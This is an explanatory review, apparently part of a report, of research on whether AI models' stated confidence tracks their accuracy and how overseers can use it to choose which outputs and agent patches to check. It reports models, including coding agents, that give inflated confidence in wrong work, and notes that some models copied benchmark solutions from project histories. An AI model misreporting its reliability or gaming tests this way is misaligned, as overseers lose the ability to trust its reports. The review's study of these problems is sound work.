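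Teams that saw these ratings failed less often than teams that saw none, but they also gave up on more tasks, perhaps because they took a bad rating as a sign that the task was hard. People steered more when the rating was poor. The researchers gave some workers random ratings instead, and people tended to follow those too. The analysis seems to have treated every task as independent although each person did several, which would make the results look more certain than they are. This is some evidence that people will use a forecast of competence but may not notice when it is worthless.

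### The maps people draw for themselves

Most people who use an AI system have no map of its competence, so they make one from the successes and failures they happen to see. This works fairly well with other people, since someone who can do university physics can usually do school arithmetic. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that this skill at judging people doesn't carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in unfamiliar ways.

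Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people use a language model's answer to one question to judge whether it can answer another. Online participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, participants didn't revise their estimate. The researchers trained a small model to predict these revisions, used it to estimate what people would expect of eight language models, and compared these expectations with the models' actual performance.

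GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when they were assumed to use a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, and worst when they were assumed to require 99% confidence. The researchers conclude that impressive answers lead people to trust the most capable models on tasks where those models fail. In one of their examples, people who saw the model Llama-2 work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

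The evidence for the reversal is thin. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and they are based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on simulated beliefs. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how much people doubted that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. For every model, people would have given those questions a roughly 60% chance of a correct answer. A safer conclusion is that people were no better at spotting the weak points of the strongest model than those of the weakest. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and people's expectations may have changed since.

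People may also pay more attention to how often a system fails than to where it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw them on hard ones (25 cents).

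If the tool did as well on the new diagrams as on the first ten, a try was worth about 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only six cents between the two cases. Participants had to write their own prompts, so their bids may also reflect doubts about their own skill, but they seem to have under-relied on the tool that made one error far more than on the tool that made five.

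Using a model for longer doesn't necessarily teach people what kinds of errors it makes. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people looked for stalled blood vessels in videos with help from an AI. Afterwards, 72% either disagreed that they knew what kinds of errors it made or were unsure. Two of the AI's three versions made one kind of error more often than the other, and only nine of the 33 people who used those versions seem to have identified which kind.

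### Teaching people the map

People can learn where a model errs if the pattern is simple and they find out each time whether the model was right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, built a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. A worker could accept the advice, gaining four cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the answer computed and earn nothing. The AI's errors followed a rule, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Always accepting the advice earns nothing on average, because four gains of four cents cancel one loss of 16. A worker who learns the rule and accepts the advice on everything except blue squares earns an average of 3.2 cents per object.

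Workers learned rules for when the model erred, and did so more easily when a rule involved few features and had no random exceptions. Bansal and colleagues' *The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* reports that the number of features in the task also affected learning. Real models' errors seldom follow such simple rules, so the game shows what people can learn in favourable conditions.

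Mozannar and colleagues tested whether lessons help people use a real model. In each lesson, a person tried an example, learned whether they and the model had been right, and then saw a description of the region the example came from, the rule for that region, and more examples. One of the two tasks involved traffic lights and had about 50 people in each group. Everyone who used the model first saw a card showing its accuracy figures.

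| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person and model, card only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Card and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Card and a recommendation on each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Card, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On traffic lights, people who had the lessons were right 5.4 percentage points more often than people who had only the card, a statistically significant gain. People with only the card did no better than people without the model, which fits the card's faults. Another group had simpler lessons, with examples and feedback but no descriptions, on regions found by a different method. They scored 80.4%, and the 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of lesson could easily be due to chance. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from practice with feedback, as in the practice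 session on guessing incomes, rather than from the map.

The lessons didn't help people answer exam questions. The model there, GPT-3.5, was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so, like the trainee in the earlier example, people had little to add by overruling it. Its one-sentence explanations also sometimes included a statement that it couldn't answer, so people may already have known when to doubt it. Showing a recommendation on each question, without lessons, seemed to make people less accurate, though that result is uncertain.

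### When an update makes the map wrong

A map describes one version of a model. Halfway through their 150-round game, Bansal and colleagues replaced the AI with one that was right 85% of the time. For some workers, the new AI made mistakes only on some of the objects the old one got wrong, such as small blue squares. For others, it also made mistakes on objects the old one got right.

Workers did better after the first kind of update. After the second, they did worse than if there had been no update, even though the AI was more accurate. If all of the new errors fell outside the blue squares, a worker who kept accepting the AI's answers on all other objects would get 65 objects in 100 right and 15 wrong, and her earnings would drop from 3.2 cents per object to 0.2.

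Ordinary retraining can produce updates of the second kind. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but it correctly predicted only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first had got right. A jump from 200 cases to 5,000 is larger than most updates, so these figures probably overstate the usual disruption.

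They also tried adding a penalty during training for each new error on cases the old model had handled correctly. Up to a point, this kept more of the old model's successes with little loss of accuracy, but beyond that point accuracy suffered. A developer who uses the penalty still has to test the new version, because the overseers' existing map describes the old one. With 120 combinations of conditions, that means another 36,000 trials.

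## Confidence stated by large language models

Testing the vehicle aid in 120 combinations of conditions is expensive but possible, because the aid does one job. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates text in reply to almost any request, so nobody can list all the conditions it will meet. Its overseers therefore seldom have a competence map for a given request. Unlike the vehicle analyst, though, they can ask the model for a number showing how likely its answer is to be right. Tests published in 2026 found that this number is informative for some models and tasks and nearly worthless for others.

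### Three sources of a confidence score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a logit for every token it could write next, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities, as it does for the vehicle aid's labels. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as a confidence score. Token probabilities are harder to use for longer answers. A model could write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", so each wording may have a low probability even when every likely answer names the same city. Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael and colleagues point out that once the reasoning contains a sentence such as "the answer should be C", the token C will almost certainly follow, whether or not C is right.

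Agreement among repeated answers is another source of confidence estimates. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model labels a vehicle "truck" in eight answers out of ten, its confidence in "truck" is 80%. Software can group answers that use different words for the same thing. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one, and the method fails when the model has learned something false and repeats it every time.

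Stated confidence is what a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It can be a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that doesn't require asking, in which a second language model reads the answer and judges how hedged it is.

An overseer outside the company that made a model can always get its stated confidence, and she can get repeated answers if she can afford them. Whether she can get token probabilities depends on the company. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that these are often unavailable for commercial models. Michael's team could not get them for OpenAI's o3, and those for DeepSeek's models were unusable. Anyone can get them for an open-weight model, whose weights are public, by running it on their own computers.

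Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared several of these signals on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, using 1,000 trivia questions:

| Signal | Area under the ROC curve | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.554 | One answer |
| Spread of the first token's probabilities | 0.701 | One answer and its token probabilities |
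| Predictor trained on the network's internal numbers | 0.805 | The weights, and questions with known answers |
| Number of right answers in ten attempts | 0.999 | Ten answers and the answer key |

The model gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its answers and was right on 57%, so its stated confidence was hardly better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The bottom row does not fairly measure how well agreement works, because it counts right answers. That requires the answer key, and an overseer who had the key would not need a confidence score. On another 2,000 questions, the model got 729 wrong on all ten attempts. When all ten wrong answers to a question were the same, agreement would have given that answer 100% confidence.

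### How good the stated numbers are

The best commercial models, which are much larger than Gemma 3 4B, do better. ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, has 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. The questions are private, so no model can have trained on them. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and gave the probability that its answer was right, with 25% defined as a random guess.

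The table shows the volunteer who served as the human baseline, three of the best models, and the five worst. The last column is the Brier score each would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, which equals the accuracy multiplied by one minus the accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
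| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The five worst models all scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The last column is a fairer comparison because it uses each model's own accuracy. By that comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stated slightly informative confidence levels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as if they had stated the same confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse, and its users would have been better off ignoring its confidence and assuming a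 55% chance of a correct answer every time.

Two models scored 0.002 lower than the volunteer, a smaller difference than the variation in the models' own scores from run to run. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, gave more useful confidence numbers by the measure in the last column. The volunteer's confidence halved the score that a constant confidence level would have earned, while Claude Opus 4.6 cut it by 43% and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 28%. Internet access may explain this, since a person who looks up a word in a book knows whether they found it. One volunteer is little evidence about people in general. An earlier web page for the benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, which used a different scoring rule, reported that people were far ahead of every model tested.

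Within each family, larger models tended to score better, and GPT-5 scored better when it spent more computation on reasoning (0.121 at the high setting against 0.141 at the low one). Release date did not reliably predict performance, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored poorly despite being among the newest models tested.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. Most models were underconfident on science trivia and on questions about reading passages, which were easy for them, but overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they were right 59% of the time.

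These sets differ in topic as well as difficulty, so the researchers built one in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and asks the model to estimate the age at which the person will die and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from official US life tables.

| Margin allowed | Average stated confidence | Real probability |
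|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Between the hardest and easiest versions, the real probability rose by 82 percentage points, but the stated confidence rose by only 46. If stated confidence increased linearly with real probability between these two versions, the models would be overconfident when the real probability was below about 66% and underconfident when it was higher.

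People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that difficulty affects accuracy directly but affects confidence only through a noisy impression of how hard the question is. On this account, confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

An overseer who subtracted the average overconfidence of nine points from every score would make the models' underconfidence on reading passages worse and still leave them overconfident on the logic puzzles. The errors are also largest on the hard questions, where she most needs to be warned.

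Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than ordinary chat models on the life-expectancy questions. Their calibration error averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models, and their stated confidence correlated more strongly with the real probability (0.94 compared with 0.48). The life-expectancy task is unusual, though, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. The researchers also dropped every question that any model failed to answer in the required format, which left only 86 of the 230 logic puzzles.

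Models' stated confidence can differ widely from their accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), each model states its confidence in each answer, and the calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. This measure gives large gaps more weight than the calibration error used so far. In August 2025, the 33 entries on Scale AI's leaderboard had errors between 34 and 89 percentage points, and the most accurate model answered only 25% of the questions correctly.

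An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Scale AI's figures from 18 February 2026:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points |

If Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident by the same amount throughout, it claimed about 96% confidence in answers that were right 46% of the time. But on ConfidenceBench it tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score, and their ordinary calibration errors were 9 and 7 points respectively. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap between 9 and 50 points, so most of the gap probably comes from the questions.

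The exam exaggerates the problem in two ways. Its organisers accepted questions only if several leading models had failed them, which tends to select cases where models are confidently wrong. Some of the answer key may also be wrong. A 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and a model that confidently gave the right answer to such a question would be marked as confidently wrong. So the figures are a reason not to trust stated confidence on very hard questions, but they are a poor estimate of the error in everyday use.

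Newer models will probably have smaller calibration errors on exams like this, even if they are no better at judging their own answers. In September 2026 the same two organisations released a refined set of 1,000 questions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 80% of them correctly. A model with that accuracy can't be overconfident by more than 20 points on average, even if it states 100% confidence in every answer.

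### Too few different numbers

Language models use few distinct confidence scores, which makes it harder for an overseer to choose which outputs to check. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence figures from chat models, and 61% of those from reasoning models, were multiples of 5%. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to classify a set of short texts. It used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had exactly 95%. An analyst with 1,000 such outputs and time to check 100 could start with the few that had lower scores, but would then have to choose at random from more than 500 with the same score.

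The confidence levels that models state may not behave like probabilities either. If a model gives a 70% chance that a vehicle is a truck, it should give a 30% chance that the vehicle is something else. When Michael and colleagues asked models for the probability of every option in a multiple-choice question, the answers did not always add up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale them. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, report that widely used confidence estimates systematically break the rules of probability, even when they look well calibrated. An overseer who combines several of these estimates, for example to work out the chance that every claim in a report is right, could get a meaningless result.

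### Why stated confidence goes wrong

One explanation is that developers test models the way schools test pupils. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so guessing always pays. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is right with probability $p$ expects

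$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is above 75%.

This is a better explanation of why models answer when they should decline than of why they state 95% confidence in those answers. A model could guess and still report that it was guessing. But a benchmark that ignores stated confidence gives developers no reason to improve it.

A second explanation is the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train the base model to predict text, then tune it to follow instructions and produce replies that people rate highly. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the tuning will favour those answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites work which found that the automated judges used in this training often favour confident replies whether or not they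 are correct. It also cites evidence that the tuning can concentrate nearly all the probability on one answer.

Their own experiments compared base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but raised the calibration error of the token probabilities by 13.1 points. The chat format, which marks off the user's turns from the assistant's, added another 2.7 points to that error. The experiments can't show how much of the added error comes from training on human preferences, because tuning includes other steps.

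Tuning also can't be the whole cause of bad stated confidence. When the researchers asked base models for a percentage, the calibration errors were already between 17 and 52 points, although the same models' token probabilities were off by only 4 to 10. (The models had to rate all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so these errors are not comparable with the nine points that Michael and colleagues found.)

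Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. They showed each tuned model a question and an answer, placing the answer either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. Confidence in the same answer was on average 16 to 27 points higher when it appeared in the model's reply, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence.

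A third explanation is that the information exists inside the network but does not reach the text. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights. They had each model answer every question 50 times to measure how often it was right on each one, then trained a simple predictor on the network's internal numbers. In one model, a single weighted sum of those numbers closely tracked the model's accuracy (a correlation of 0.80), even though nobody had asked it about confidence. A different weighted sum predicted the confidence percentage the model would state.

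If the stated percentage came from the model's internal estimate of its accuracy, the two sets of weights should resemble each other. Miao and Ungar found that the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites, stayed below 0.04. This alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also have a cosine near zero. They also compared the difference between high- and low-confidence cases with the difference between high- and low-accuracy ones. Here the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. Asking for an answer and a confidence level together, as most users would, may therefore be the worst way to get a confidence level.

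In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a language model that raise its stated confidence. They took questions that two models with three billion weights each had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, left everything else unchanged, and traced which components responded. Most of the effect came from a small group of components in the middle and later layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high confidence numbers over low ones. The components were much the same for trivia, exam and search-engine questions. The researchers conclude that these components respond to the presence of an answer, largely regardless of whether it is right, and may produce high confidence by default.

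They searched only among cases where the stated confidence fell sharply when the right answer replaced the wrong one. That is an odd subset, since a sensible model would become more confident. The main weakness of both papers, though, is that they tested models far smaller than commercial ones. The best commercial models on ConfidenceBench clearly do convey some information about their accuracy in their text.

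### Rewards, steering and recalibration

The most direct remedy is to reward models for accurate confidence. Developers already train models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding right answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, describe a method that adds a Brier penalty:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

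When Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model this way, its calibration error fell, but its discrimination (its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) did not improve. The trained model was 39.1% less accurate on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. It had learned to shift the few confidence values it usually gave to match its average accuracy.

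The reason is that this kind of training can only reward what the model actually writes. Before training, each of three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than one answer in 20. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that a model states the value $i$, $\eta_i$ the logit behind it, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ the average expected reward over all values. The push that training gives to that value is

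$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right, but it says "95%" on 99 attempts out of 100 and "40%" on one. The expected Brier penalty is 0.54 for "95%" and 0.24 for "40%", so "40%" is much better, but the push towards it is only about 0.003. If the model said each value half the time, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong.

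Wang and colleagues therefore give the model an extra round of training first, using examples with a wide range of confidence values. The target for each example is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the score for that particular answer, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a question on 30 of 50 attempts, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%, so the targets still average 60% across the 50 attempts. They report that this improved calibration and discrimination for five reward methods on 16 benchmarks, with about the same accuracy.

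Cacioli preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten attempts it got right. To avoid teaching the model false answers, he left out questions where its most common answer was wrong. That removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and the model's discrimination between right and wrong answers fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he put the omitted questions back, it rose to 0.774. But the model then almost always gave its confidence as either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50%. Answers marked 95% were right 77% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22% of the time. The second experiment was not preregistered and used one small model, so it needs repeating.

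Other training methods include *ConfTuner*, which adjusts a model with a loss based on the Brier score and needs no examples of correct confidence. All of these methods require the ability to retrain the model.

Steering changes a model's internal numbers while it runs. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the pattern they associated with inflated confidence, or set the components that produced it to an average value. On one set of trivia questions, the best settings cut calibration error from 0.492 to 0.111 in one model and from 0.570 to 0.018 in the other. On exam questions, the error fell by only about a third in the first model and a little over half in the second.

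The calibration error of 0.018 is less impressive than it looks because that setting had a Brier score of 0.161, worse than the 0.146 of a milder form of steering whose calibration error was 0.063. Overwriting a component with the same value for every question probably removes some of the differences in confidence between answers and so moves the model towards giving every answer the same confidence. That constant can be calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that steering beats ordinary recalibration.

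Miao and Ungar instead read the model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steer its stated confidence to match. They report a four- to sevenfold improvement in calibration. But anyone with enough access to read that estimate could show it to the overseer directly.

An organisation can recalibrate a model's stated confidence without access to the network, by using answers with known outcomes to correct the numbers, as engineers do for classifiers. This takes little effort, and it would have corrected Cacioli's two-value model, since 77% and 22% are usable scores. But recalibration cannot separate answers that share the same number, and because of the hard-easy effect, a correction fitted to easy questions would worsen overconfidence on hard ones. An organisation therefore has to recalibrate for each kind of task, which is difficult for a general-purpose assistant because its users keep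 giving it new kinds.

Overseers who can only type questions have two easy options. They can ask for the confidence in a separate conversation from the answer, as Miao and Ungar's result suggests, or paste the answer in as if they had written it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the second option cut the calibration error of stated percentages by an average of 18 points. Most of the error would remain, since tuned models' percentages were off by about 61 points in the preceding test.

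### How readers take hedges, tone and length

Most users never ask for a percentage and judge the model's confidence from its wording, which is less precise than a number. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues let models choose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high" and converted these to equally spaced numbers, so "high" counted as 83%. A reader who takes "high" to mean 95% will rely on the answer more than one who takes it to mean 83%. Models also favored their own answers most when they used phrases, by 27 points on average, compared with 18 for percentages.

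Hedges can make readers less likely to accept a language model's answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the search engine's answers began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in it and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. The effect of an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" was weaker and could have been due to chance.

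Both this result and the earlier finding that hedged phrases lowered acceptance without improving accuracy are what one would expect if the benefit of hedging depends on which answers are hedged. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and hedges 30. If it hedges at random, the hedges will cover about 21 right answers and nine wrong ones, and a reader who rejects every hedged answer will lose more than she gains unless she has better answers to replace them. If the hedges cover 20 wrong answers and ten right ones, rejecting the hedged answers is a good policy. Hedges, like confidence scores, are useful only if they separate right answers from wrong ones. Training a model to sound modest in every answer will lower readers' trust without calibrating it.

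Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with the models' explanations. People tended to overestimate the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. An overseer may therefore trust a detailed report more than a one-line answer from the same model that is just as likely to be right.

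The same researchers rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' confidence then came closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Words can therefore convey uncertainty usefully, but the researchers had to choose them using a confidence signal that was not in the text. An overseer of a commercial model often has only the text, and its tone and length are shaped by the developer's training.

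## When an AI agent forecasts its own success

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web search or a command line, to produce something like a repaired program or a research report. Agents produce such work quickly, but checking it can take a person hours. An organisation may therefore ask the agent for a confidence score, an estimate of how likely its work is to be right, and have people review only the work that scores low.

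An agent forecasting its own success has to account for a whole chain of actions. If each of 20 steps independently had a 98% chance of being right and any mistake ruined the result, the chance of success would be 67%. But agents repair some of their mistakes, so they can't forecast success just by multiplying the probabilities for each step.

### Three models and 100 programming tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They randomly chose 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real programming tasks that require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. An agent solves a task if its patch, or change to the program, passes a set of tests. Each of three models attempted all 100 tasks, in runs of up to about 15 minutes.

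A second copy of the same model then estimated the probability of success. This reviewer could read the code but not run it. It gave an estimate before the work began, when it had only the task and the existing code, then at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and again when the patch was finished. In a final version, the reviewer had to look for bugs in the finished patch before estimating.

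| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| ROC area, before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| ROC area, after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| ROC area, after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error, after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error, after a search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
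| Brier score, after the work | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score if it always stated its success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The forecasts made after the work were far too high, and they ranked good patches above bad ones at close to the chance rate (0.5). Gemini gave nearly every patch about 100%, whether or not it worked. Each model would have had a much better Brier score if it had forecast its own average success rate for every patch (last row).

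Seeing the finished patch did not improve the forecasts. Forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better for all three models, although the differences could easily be chance. For Claude, the 95% interval for the area under the ROC curve was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The researchers suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the forecast before the work was 45% because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting and could not look it up. After the reviewer saw a tidy patch, the forecast rose to 82%, but the patch failed.

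The agent's forecasts usually fell as it worked, but by about as much on tasks it solved as on tasks it failed. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58% to 17%, below its true success rate, and the drop was slightly larger on the tasks it solved. An overseer who stopped every run when confidence fell would have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced calibration error for every model. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information and gave the patch 25%, and it did fail. For Gemini and Claude, looking for bugs lowered forecasts more for bad patches than for good ones (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, 16 versus 8 for Claude). A useful check should do this, but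 there were so few successes that the difference could be chance.

For GPT, the search for bugs lowered forecasts by 12 points for bad patches and 11 for good ones, so it didn't help the reviewer tell them apart. Recalibrating the forecasts with Platt scaling worked better. This method fits an S-shaped curve that adjusts forecasts to match observed success rates, and it cut GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the search. An error that small on 100 tasks suggests that the researchers fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks, so the error would probably be larger on new ones. But recalibration costs almost nothing, while the search more than doubled the cost of each review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

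Asking several models didn't solve the problem either. Before the work began, all three agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Could faulty tests explain the gap?

The forecasts may have been better than they look, because a correct patch can fail a bad test. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The paper's automated review flagged 27.4%, and experienced engineers flagged 34.1%. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions.

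Suppose 30 of the 100 tasks were broken in this way and no patch could pass them. Leaving them out would raise the success rates to 50% for GPT, 31% for Gemini and 39% for Claude. The gap between forecast and success would shrink from 38 points to about 23 for GPT, from 55 to 46 for Gemini and from 34 to 22 for Claude. Faulty tests would then explain roughly two fifths of GPT's overconfidence, a sixth of Gemini's and a third of Claude's.

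Under the most generous assumption, that every patch for a broken task was correct, the gaps would shrink to 8, 25 and 4 points. That assumption is hard to believe, because the models solved only a third to a half of the sound tasks.

Even the moderate correction is probably too large. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete patches pass. The automated review found this problem in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found it in 9.4%. OpenAI reports that the best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so at least a third of the broken tasks must be passable. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15% to 24%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some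 models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Such copying would inflate success rates.

Faulty tests also make GPT's forecasts look worse at separating good patches from bad ones, because they record some good patches as failures. If GPT actually solved half of the 30 broken tasks, 15 of its 65 recorded failures were good patches. If those 15 had the same forecasts as its other good patches, correcting the labels would raise the ROC area of its forecasts after the work from 0.58 to about 0.60. On the most generous assumption, it would reach 0.65. The faulty tests therefore explain some of the overconfidence but very little of the poor discrimination.

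### What a review threshold lets through

Suppose a team receives 100 patches, 70 of them bad, and skips review whenever the forecast is 0.7 or higher. In the ordinary reviews by Kaddour and colleagues, 72% of the failed patches had a forecast that high, so about 50 bad patches would be accepted without review. After the search for bugs, the share was 45%, so about 32 would be.

Most of that improvement could come from people reviewing more patches. If the forecasts did not separate good patches from bad ones at all, 72% of the 30 good patches would also skip review. The team would read the 28 patches that did not skip review and find about 20 bad ones, or 70%, the same share as in a random sample. With the search for bugs, it would read 55 patches instead of 28, and the extra reading would account for the whole drop in missed bad patches from 50 to 32. Where the search improves the ranking,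 as it may for Claude, the team would catch somewhat more.

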